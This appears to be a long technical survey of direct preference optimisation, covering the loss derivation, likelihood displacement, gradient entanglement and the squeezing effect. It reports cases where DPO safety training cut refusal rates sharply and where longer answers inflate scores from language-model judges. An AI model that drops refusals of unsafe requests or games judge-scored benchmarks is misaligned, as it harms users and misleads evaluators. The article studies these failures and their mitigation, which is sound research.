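# Unintended behaviours in direct preference optimisation of language models, and how they are mitigated

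## How direct preference optimisation works and what its loss leaves open

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI model has rated above the other. Training makes the better-rated response more likely relative to the worse-rated one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a shorter way to achieve the same goal as the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people will like, then have the language model generate text and reinforce whatever the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function (a number that training reduces), which developers can compute directly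 from the pairs.

DPO did well in early tests. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF, and human raters comparing the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. The models were small, with at most 6 billion parameters, but the method was simple and needed little compute, and it spread widely. Researchers then found that the loss could fall smoothly while the model became less likely to give the responses it was supposed to learn, complied with requests it used to refuse, or wrote longer answers. The derivation of the loss shows how this is possible.

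### Responses as probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a complete response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A 40-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about 37% has a log-probability of about −40. Lowering a log-probability by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add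 up to one, so when some responses become less likely, others must become more likely.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In that stage, developers train a model pretrained on a large body of text on example responses, raising the probability of each example token by token. DPO uses the fine-tuned model as the starting point of the policy and a frozen copy of it as the reference model (π_ref below). The loss measures every change in the policy relative to this reference model.

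### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The two responses in a pair can be sampled from the model itself and rated by people or another model, or they can come from a fixed dataset of responses written by other models. In the original recipe the reference model supplies the responses, though Rafailov and colleagues expected most practitioners to prefer reusing public data. Much of the later research uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built without human raters. They collected 63,967 instructions and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced about 340,000 pairs.

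Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used this dataset in both ways. They trained some models on the UltraFeedback pairs unchanged. For others they kept only the prompts, sampled five new responses from the model to be trained, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst. The model already tends to produce responses sampled this way, whereas a fixed dataset may contain text it would hardly ever write.

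To turn such ratings into a training signal, DPO needs an assumption about how ratings relate to quality. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

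If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on this.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF already used:

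maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is computed by drawing responses from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly it is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

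This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β. The last two terms together are the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), with the sign reversed. That product is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses, so one divides it by its sum, Z(x). The objective is then the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

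π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each response weighted up or down according to its reward. Nobody can use the formula as it stands, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is to put the policy in training in the place of the unknown optimum, and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Writing y⁺ for the preferred and y⁻ for the dispreferred response, the loss for one pair is

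L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, which is beta times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. This is why the original paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Subtracting the reference model's margin gives the relative margin, and the loss depends only on beta times this relative margin.

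Because Z(x) cancels, DPO takes little compute, but its loss does not depend on the absolute level of the rewards. If the data compared every possible response to a prompt, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would still fix that level. Real data compares only two or a few responses out of an astronomical number.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the exact solution also assumes the policy can represent any distribution, with a separate parameter for every prompt-response pair. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. DPO and RLHF may then arrive at different policies.

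### Beta and the gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to the model's parameters:

∇L = −β × σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) × [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. The square bracket contains one term that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and another, of equal weight, that lowers that of the dispreferred response. The factor in front, σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ), weights the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero. It approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs it ranks clearly right, so training concentrates on the pairs still ranked wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weight necessary, because a simpler method that raised one log-probability and lowered the other without it produced summaries that degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens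 of times.

Beta is usually described as controlling how far the policy can move from the reference model, with smaller values allowing more movement. The default in the original experiments was 0.1, with 0.5 for summarisation. Kruzhilov (2026) showed in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that beta also multiplies the gradient and so changes the size of each step. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The policy ended up farthest from the reference model at a beta of 0.002 (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token) and less far at 0.01 (0.54), as the usual description predicts. Below 0.002, the gradients were so weak that the policy hardly moved. Commonly used adaptive optimisers hide part of this effect.

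Kruzhilov also found that loss values from runs with different betas are not comparable. Since the loss depends only on the product of beta and the relative margin, two runs can have nearly the same loss curve even though one policy has moved several times as far as the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −42. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses are −45 and −57.

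The implicit reward of the preferred response is now 0.1 × (−45 + 40) = −0.5, and that of the dispreferred response is 0.1 × (−57 + 42) = −1.5. The difference is 1.0 in favour of the preferred response, so the loss has fallen to −log σ(1) = 0.313. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27 because the implicit rewards now rank the two responses correctly. Yet the preferred response is e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than before training. The loss fell only because the dispreferred response is now about 3.3 million times less likely.

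Final log-probabilities of −35 and −47, or of −40 and −52, would have produced the same loss, because the relative margin is 10 in all three cases. In the original example, the probability that both responses lost has gone to other responses, which nobody rated and which do not appear in the loss. The change would also be hard to notice in individual tokens, since a fall from −40 to −45 in a 40-token response lowers the typical token's probability from 37% to 32%.

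The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as training reduces the loss. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one. But it was harmful when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, because the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

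The same loss also allows rankings to stay wrong or reverse. It measures improvement relative to the reference model, so if the reference model ranked a pair wrongly, the policy can improve substantially on that pair and still give the dispreferred response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most of the preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO reverses a correct preference order even with unlimited clean data.

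Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the objective still improves but the true quality of the responses declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed it in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In some runs it appeared after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

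Length bias is the tendency of responses to grow longer during training without a matching gain in quality. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) first reported it for DPO. Preference data often favours longer answers, but *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces part of the effect to the DPO objective.

### How researchers measure the result

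A falling loss is weak evidence that a model has improved, so other measures are needed. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how often a judge preferred a DPO model's responses and either the model's loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs by implicit reward.

Log-probability curves are the most direct diagnostic. They plot the average log-probability of the preferred and of the dispreferred responses during training. The curves show displacement immediately, but not which responses gained probability. Finding that out requires sampling from the model and reading its outputs.

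The usual measure for safety training is the refusal rate, the share of unsafe requests that a model declines. This rate depends on what counts as declining. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Any other response counts as a refusal, including a "Sure" with nothing useful after it. Every prompt in the test is unsafe, so a model that refused every request, safe or unsafe, would score 100%.

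Studies of DPO mostly measure general quality with three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These three and SORRY-Bench all use another language model as the judge.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Judge | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Compares the response with one from GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
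| Arena-Hard | 500 hard, mostly technical prompts | Compares the response with one from an early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Grades the response on its own | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories | Sorts the response into fulfilment or refusal | A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | Refusal (or fulfilment) rate |

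The raw AlpacaEval win rate is easy to inflate with longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, how much longer or shorter it is than the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. Under this length-controlled win rate, the same two prompts scored 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of human voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models.

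Correcting for length can change conclusions about DPO. In the leaderboard figures that Meng and colleagues report, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO has a raw win rate of 37.9%, compared with 29.1% for Claude 3 Opus, whose answers are about a quarter shorter. After the correction, their win rates are almost equal, at 40.3% and 40.5%. The correction covers only length, so it does not remove a judge's bias towards lists or a confident tone.

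The benchmarks also differ in how well they distinguish between models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which was built from prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. It also measured what share of pairs among 20 leading models each benchmark could separate with confidence. Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Later studies, such as *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025), still reported all three.

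The judges are only partly reliable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Arena-Hard runs every comparison in both orders for this reason. When they padded answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

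Experiments that train on UltraFeedback carry a further risk because GPT-4 supplied the ratings and a closely related model grades the results. A model that has learned GPT-4's preferences will do well on such a test even when people do not share them. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, when simply asked to pick the better summary, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they changed the instruction to ask for concision.

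## Why the preferred response loses probability

Likelihood displacement can happen with a single prompt and single-token answers. Razin and colleagues built this minimal case because earlier researchers had attributed the displacement to more complicated conditions: too little model capacity, many training examples, many tokens per response, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

### One prompt and one token

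Razin and colleagues took their prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must accept or reject as something it would say. They used statements about whether the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned three models to answer in one word, such as No, Never or Maybe for statements that fitted the undesirable view that they do, and Yes or Sure for statements that didn't. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one word as the preferred response and another as the dispreferred. They did this for ten prompts per pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

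| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" | None |
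| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no" | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words in a pair had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred word went to separate tokens for the same word, in lower case or with a space in front, which does no harm. Some of it went to words with the opposite meaning when the pair had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average within five steps, and this happened in all eight runs the researchers kept.

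The table shows the largest falls between any two steps of training, which don't always start from the model's initial state. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer Yes over No, Yes gained 0.87 in the first five steps, lost most of that gain, and finished 0.18 above where it had started. The reversal of meaning was also temporary. By step 25, the OLMo-1B model that had jumped to Yes had put nearly all its probability on lower-case "no". In the other two models, the opposite words gained less regularly. After five steps, Yeah was among the three biggest gainers in one of ten Gemma-2B runs, and No and Never were each among the top three in one of five Llama-3-8B runs.

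Even so, the experiment shows that the effect doesn't require the conditions in the earlier explanations. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one answer to one prompt. The effect also persisted without the fine-tuning stage, when the probability of Sure fell from 0.99 to almost zero in Llama-3-8B. Without that stage, most of the tokens that gained probability were harmless, but in Gemma-2B, Yes gained 0.40 early on in seven of ten runs that trained the model to prefer No over Never. Razin and colleagues also tried IPO, a related loss with a fixed target margin instead of an ever larger one. The probability of Yes again rose in OLMo-1B, by 0.50 on average after 25 steps.

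### How the two gradients interact

The cause lies in how one training step affects both responses at once. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the dispreferred response. Each gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that response's log-probability fastest. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, showed that a training step on any loss built from these two log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

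w⁺ g⁺ − w⁻ g⁻

The incentives, w⁺ and w⁻, are the weights that the loss puts on raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the dispreferred one. The model and the data fix the two gradients, so the choice of loss affects the step only through the incentives. In DPO they are always equal, since each is beta times the pair's weight.

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with the step. This gives

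rate of change of log π(y⁺ | x) = w⁺ ‖g⁺‖² − w⁻ ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

rate of change of log π(y⁻ | x) = w⁺ ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − w⁻ ‖g⁻‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the norm, or length, of a gradient, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, which equals the product of their norms and the gradient cosine ρ (rho). The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the first equation, the first term is the push the preferred response gets from its own gradient, and the second is a side effect of lowering the dispreferred response's probability. If the gradients point in similar directions, lowering the dispreferred response's probability also pushes down that of the preferred response.

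Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, named this coupling gradient entanglement and worked out what it means for DPO. With equal incentives, the margin grows at a rate proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. There are three possible outcomes for the two responses themselves:

- The preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls, if the inner product is smaller than both squared norms.
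- Both fall, with the dispreferred response falling faster, if the inner product is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖².
- Both rise, with the preferred response rising faster, if the inner product is larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖².

The last outcome can be harmful too. If the dispreferred response is unsafe, training has made it more likely while improving the loss.

These conditions refine the usual explanation that displacement happens when the two responses are too similar. Under DPO, the preferred response loses probability only if ρ‖g⁻‖ is larger than ‖g⁺‖. Since ρ is at most 1, the dispreferred response must also have the longer gradient. If the gradients were equally long, DPO would still raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred one, even if the two were very similar.

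Yuan and colleagues observed in their experiments that the dispreferred gradient is often larger than the preferred one. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients at the model's output. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, which is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for a near-certain one. DPO makes the dispreferred response's tokens less likely, which can enlarge the gradient that pulls down the preferred response's probability.

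The gradients tend to point in similar directions because two answers to one prompt usually share a language, a subject, a format and many words. Yuan and colleagues proved for simplified models that the inner product of the gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. They also found that it can be large and positive for whole responses but small or negative for individual tokens. For example, if two solutions to an arithmetic problem differ only in the final number, the shared wording makes their overall gradients similar, even though the gradients for the two final numbers may not be.

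### The disentanglement band

Since the loss affects a step only through the incentives, one can ask which incentives would give the intended result. The answer depends on the incentive ratio, w⁺ divided by w⁻. When ρ is positive, the preferred response doesn't fall and the dispreferred one doesn't rise as long as

ρ × ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ ≤ w⁺ / w⁻ ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both responses lose probability, and above it both gain.

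Suppose the preferred response's gradient has norm 1, the dispreferred one's has norm 2, and ρ is 0.8. The inner product is then 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band. With both incentives set to 1, the preferred response changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the dispreferred one at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The table compares this with larger weights on the preferred response.

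| Incentives (preferred, dispreferred) | Ratio | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, as in DPO | 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | +3.4 | +4.0 | −0.6 |

Only the ratio of 2 moves both responses in the intended directions, but it widens the margin more slowly than DPO does, so DPO would look better to someone who tracked only the margin. At a ratio of 5 the margin shrinks, because raising the preferred response raises the dispreferred one even faster. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response alone would also shrink the margin here, since it would raise the preferred response at a rate of 1 and the dispreferred one at 1.6.

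The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. With the same norms and a ρ of 0.99, it would run only from 1.98 to 2.02, and a fixed ratio would almost certainly fall outside it. The norms and ρ also differ between pairs and change during training, so a ratio that works at one step may not work at the next.

Chen and colleagues tracked the band while training models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The gradient cosine was typically positive. On Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses. CPO, which adds a constant to the preferred response's incentive, sometimes raised both. Losses that score the two responses in separate terms stayed inside the band more often, but one of them, DDRO, left it on the same model. Chen and colleagues also designed a correction, reward calibration, that rescales the two incentives during training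 to keep their ratio near the middle of the band.

The equations describe one small step on one pair. Real training averages many pairs in each step and uses optimisers that rescale the gradients, so the band can't predict an exact path. Chen and colleagues use it to find the direction in which a loss tends to push, and they found that training sometimes started outside the intended regime and entered it later.

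### Which responses gain the lost probability

By the same calculation, the log-probability of any response z outside the pair, with gradient g_z, changes at a rate of w⁺⟨g_z, g⁺⟩ − w⁻⟨g_z, g⁻⟩. Under DPO, a response gains probability if its gradient overlaps more with that of the preferred response than with that of the dispreferred one. Identifying these responses requires looking at how a language model computes probabilities.

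A model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding. The inner product of the two lists is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Razin and colleagues proved that when DPO trains on one pair of single-token responses, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. Other tokens therefore gain log-probability according to how well their unembeddings line up with this difference, apart from an amount that is the same for all of them. The preferred token can lose probability if its unembedding resembles the dispreferred token's, or if the unembeddings of other likely tokens line up well with the difference.

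A small invented example shows how Yes can gain from a comparison of No with Never. Suppose an unembedding has only two numbers, the first for assent (positive) or denial (negative) and the second for emphasis:

- No is (−1, 0).
- Never is (−1.5, 1), a stronger and more emphatic denial.
- Yes is (1, 0).

The difference between No and Never is (0.5, −1). Its first number is positive because No is a milder denial than Never, so the difference points towards assent. If the hidden embedding moves one small unit in this direction, the logit of Yes rises by 0.5, that of No falls by 0.5 and that of Never falls by 1.75. Suppose the model initially gave No a probability of 60%, Yes 30% and Never 10%. After the softmax, the log-probability of Yes rises by about 0.83 units, while that of No falls by about 0.18 and that of Never by about 1.43. The model has learned to prefer No over Never, but it has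 also moved towards Yes.

The example leaves out the change that training makes to the unembeddings. This change always helps the preferred token, so in a real model the probability of No falls only when the effect of the moving hidden embedding is larger. For every pair that Razin and colleagues tested in their three models, the part of the difference at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding was larger than the part along it. This helps explain why the tokens that gain probability need not resemble the preferred one.

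For responses of several tokens, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. The proof contains an inner product between the hidden embeddings for every combination of a position in the preferred response and a position in the dispreferred one, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When a coefficient is positive, similar hidden embeddings lower the probability of the preferred response. On average across the three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive. Setting all the coefficients to one gives the CHES score, which Razin and colleagues used to find the pairs that cause the most displacement.

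All these theorems simplify by treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change on its own. In a real network, the same weights produce every hidden embedding, so changing one changes the others. The theorems also describe the rate of change at one moment, not the result of a whole training run. The CHES score's success in real models suggests that the simplification preserves something important. But for longer responses, the theorems don't show which kinds of answer will gain probability, because the signs of the coefficients for an arbitrary third response are hard to predict.

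A further theorem explains why larger datasets can make displacement worse, even though a single example is enough to cause it. Suppose a model should answer Maybe to one prompt, while another training example teaches it to prefer Yes over No. If the model already gives Yes a higher probability than No on the first prompt, the second example will usually shift probability from Maybe towards Yes on that prompt. This happens even though the examples don't contradict each other, because the model represents their prompts in similar ways. Among the Persona prompts that Razin and colleagues used, every pair had hidden embeddings with a positive inner product.

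### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a different account of where the probability goes, based on the half of the DPO step that lowers the dispreferred response. When training lowers one token's logit, the gradient through the softmax raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token's logit rises most, so that token gains probability at the expense of the rest. They call this the squeezing effect.

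Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last one is dispreferred. A step of size 1 that trains only against this token changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains ten percentage points, but the dispreferred token had only one to lose, so most of the gain comes from the two middle tokens, even though neither was dispreferred. If the 20% token had been the dispreferred one, the top token would have gained about 18 points, more than 14 of them from the dispreferred token.

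This is why Ren and Sutherland expect the effect to be worst when the dispreferred response is already unlikely. Fixed datasets often contain such responses, while the model's own samples start out more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the theory at greater length, gives this as a reason that training on the model's own responses often works better.

To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the original responses, versions reworded by ChatGPT, and other text. All of these became less likely during DPO. The probabilities of reworded preferred responses fell more slowly than those of reworded dispreferred responses, so the models were learning the preference.

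Ren and Sutherland then looked for the missing probability in the model's most probable next token at each position in a preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred responses themselves had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The top tokens don't form a response that the model would write, because each one follows text taken from the preferred response. The result therefore shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not that any particular answer became more likely. They suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

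They also tried to weaken the effect by fine-tuning a model on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the dispreferred response would no longer be unlikely. They compared it with a model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. Before DPO, the model trained on both was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. Its other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. After six passes, its win rates fell to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with Claude 3.

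Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation. Ren and Sutherland proved their result for a simple model with a fixed hidden embedding and single-token responses, and they considered only the push against the dispreferred token. DPO also pushes the preferred token up. In this model, the two pushes have equal and opposite effects on every other logit, so those logits don't change. The preferred token's logit rises, and the dispreferred token's falls by the same amount. Razin and colleagues proved that, with single-token responses, the preferred token's probability can fall only if the hidden embedding also changes.

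The two pushes cancel exactly only while they act at the same point in the text. After the first token where two longer responses differ, the model predicts from two different contexts, and raising a token's probability in one doesn't fully offset lowering a token's probability in the other. Squeezing may therefore still contribute to real training, as the growing concentration in Ren and Sutherland's experiments suggests. They acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are involved.

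The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. Razin's theorem concerns gains in log-probability, which are relative. A token that doubles from 0.001% to 0.002% gains as much log-probability as one that doubles from 20% to 40%, but only the second changes what the model usually writes. A token can quickly come to dominate a model's answers only if its unembedding fits the direction of training and it already has a fair amount of probability.

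Later work has mostly continued to focus on the push against the dispreferred response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already ranks as clearly worse. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but the paper finds that the weight is often still too large to suppress their gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) connects the effect to the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. It finds that lowering a response's probability makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions of highest curvature. That paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, but it is clearer to separate them because displacement is an observed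 fall in probability and squeezing is one possible cause of it.

### When a fall in probability is harmless

We should expect the preferred response's probability to fall somewhat when developers have already fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. Suppose the fine-tuning worked so well that these responses look like typical samples from the reference model π_ref. The average of log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x) over them is then a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If the policy π moves away from the reference model at all, the average log-probability of these responses must fall.

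DPO does not always lower the preferred response's likelihood, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a version of this argument in which the fall is inevitable. Preferred responses are usually a selection, such as the better of two samples, and a policy can raise the average likelihood of the selected responses while lowering that of the rejected ones. Razin and colleagues found groups of UltraFeedback pairs on which DPO raised the preferred responses' log-probability. The argument applies best when the reference model has learned the preferred responses closely. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning before DPO made the later fall steeper.

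Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability matters depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when it is harmless, and catastrophic when the responses that gain are substantially worse than the preferred one. For example, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic. A long answer can lose a lot of log-probability just because the model now words the same content differently. Because DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting.

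The risk is higher when few responses are acceptable. A request for a poem has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them may well go to another, whereas a mathematics problem may have only one correct result. Razin and colleagues count earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests as likely cases of catastrophic displacement. Safety training is also at risk because the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer, as the drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate showed.

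Whether it is a problem for the preferred response to lose probability depends partly on its quality. Yuan and colleagues argue that its probability should rise, or at least not fall, when it is an ideal answer, such as a human demonstration or the output of a much stronger model that a smaller one is meant to imitate. The right outcome is less clear when both responses come from a model still in training. The preferred response may then be only the better of two poor answers, and the model would improve by shifting probability from it to a better third answer.

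## Refusal training that weakens refusals, and the choice of preference pairs

A model that already refuses most unsafe requests is hard to improve with DPO. When it generates both responses in a preference pair, both are often refusals, so the pair contains little information about what the model should stop doing. Razin and colleagues tested this situation with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training.

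### How the refusal rates fell

They took the 450 unsafe prompts in the version of SORRY-Bench they used, removed 15 that lacked human-labelled example responses, and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the benchmark's judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a small ranking model called PairRM chose between them.

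More than 70% of the resulting pairs consisted of two refusals. In such a pair, DPO lowers the probability of a good refusal because PairRM rated another one slightly higher. One of Llama's pairs contained two short refusals that ended with the same sentence offering other help. After training, the model complied at length with the request in that pair.

After one pass through the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Over the same training, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 48 in Llama and 59 in Gemma.

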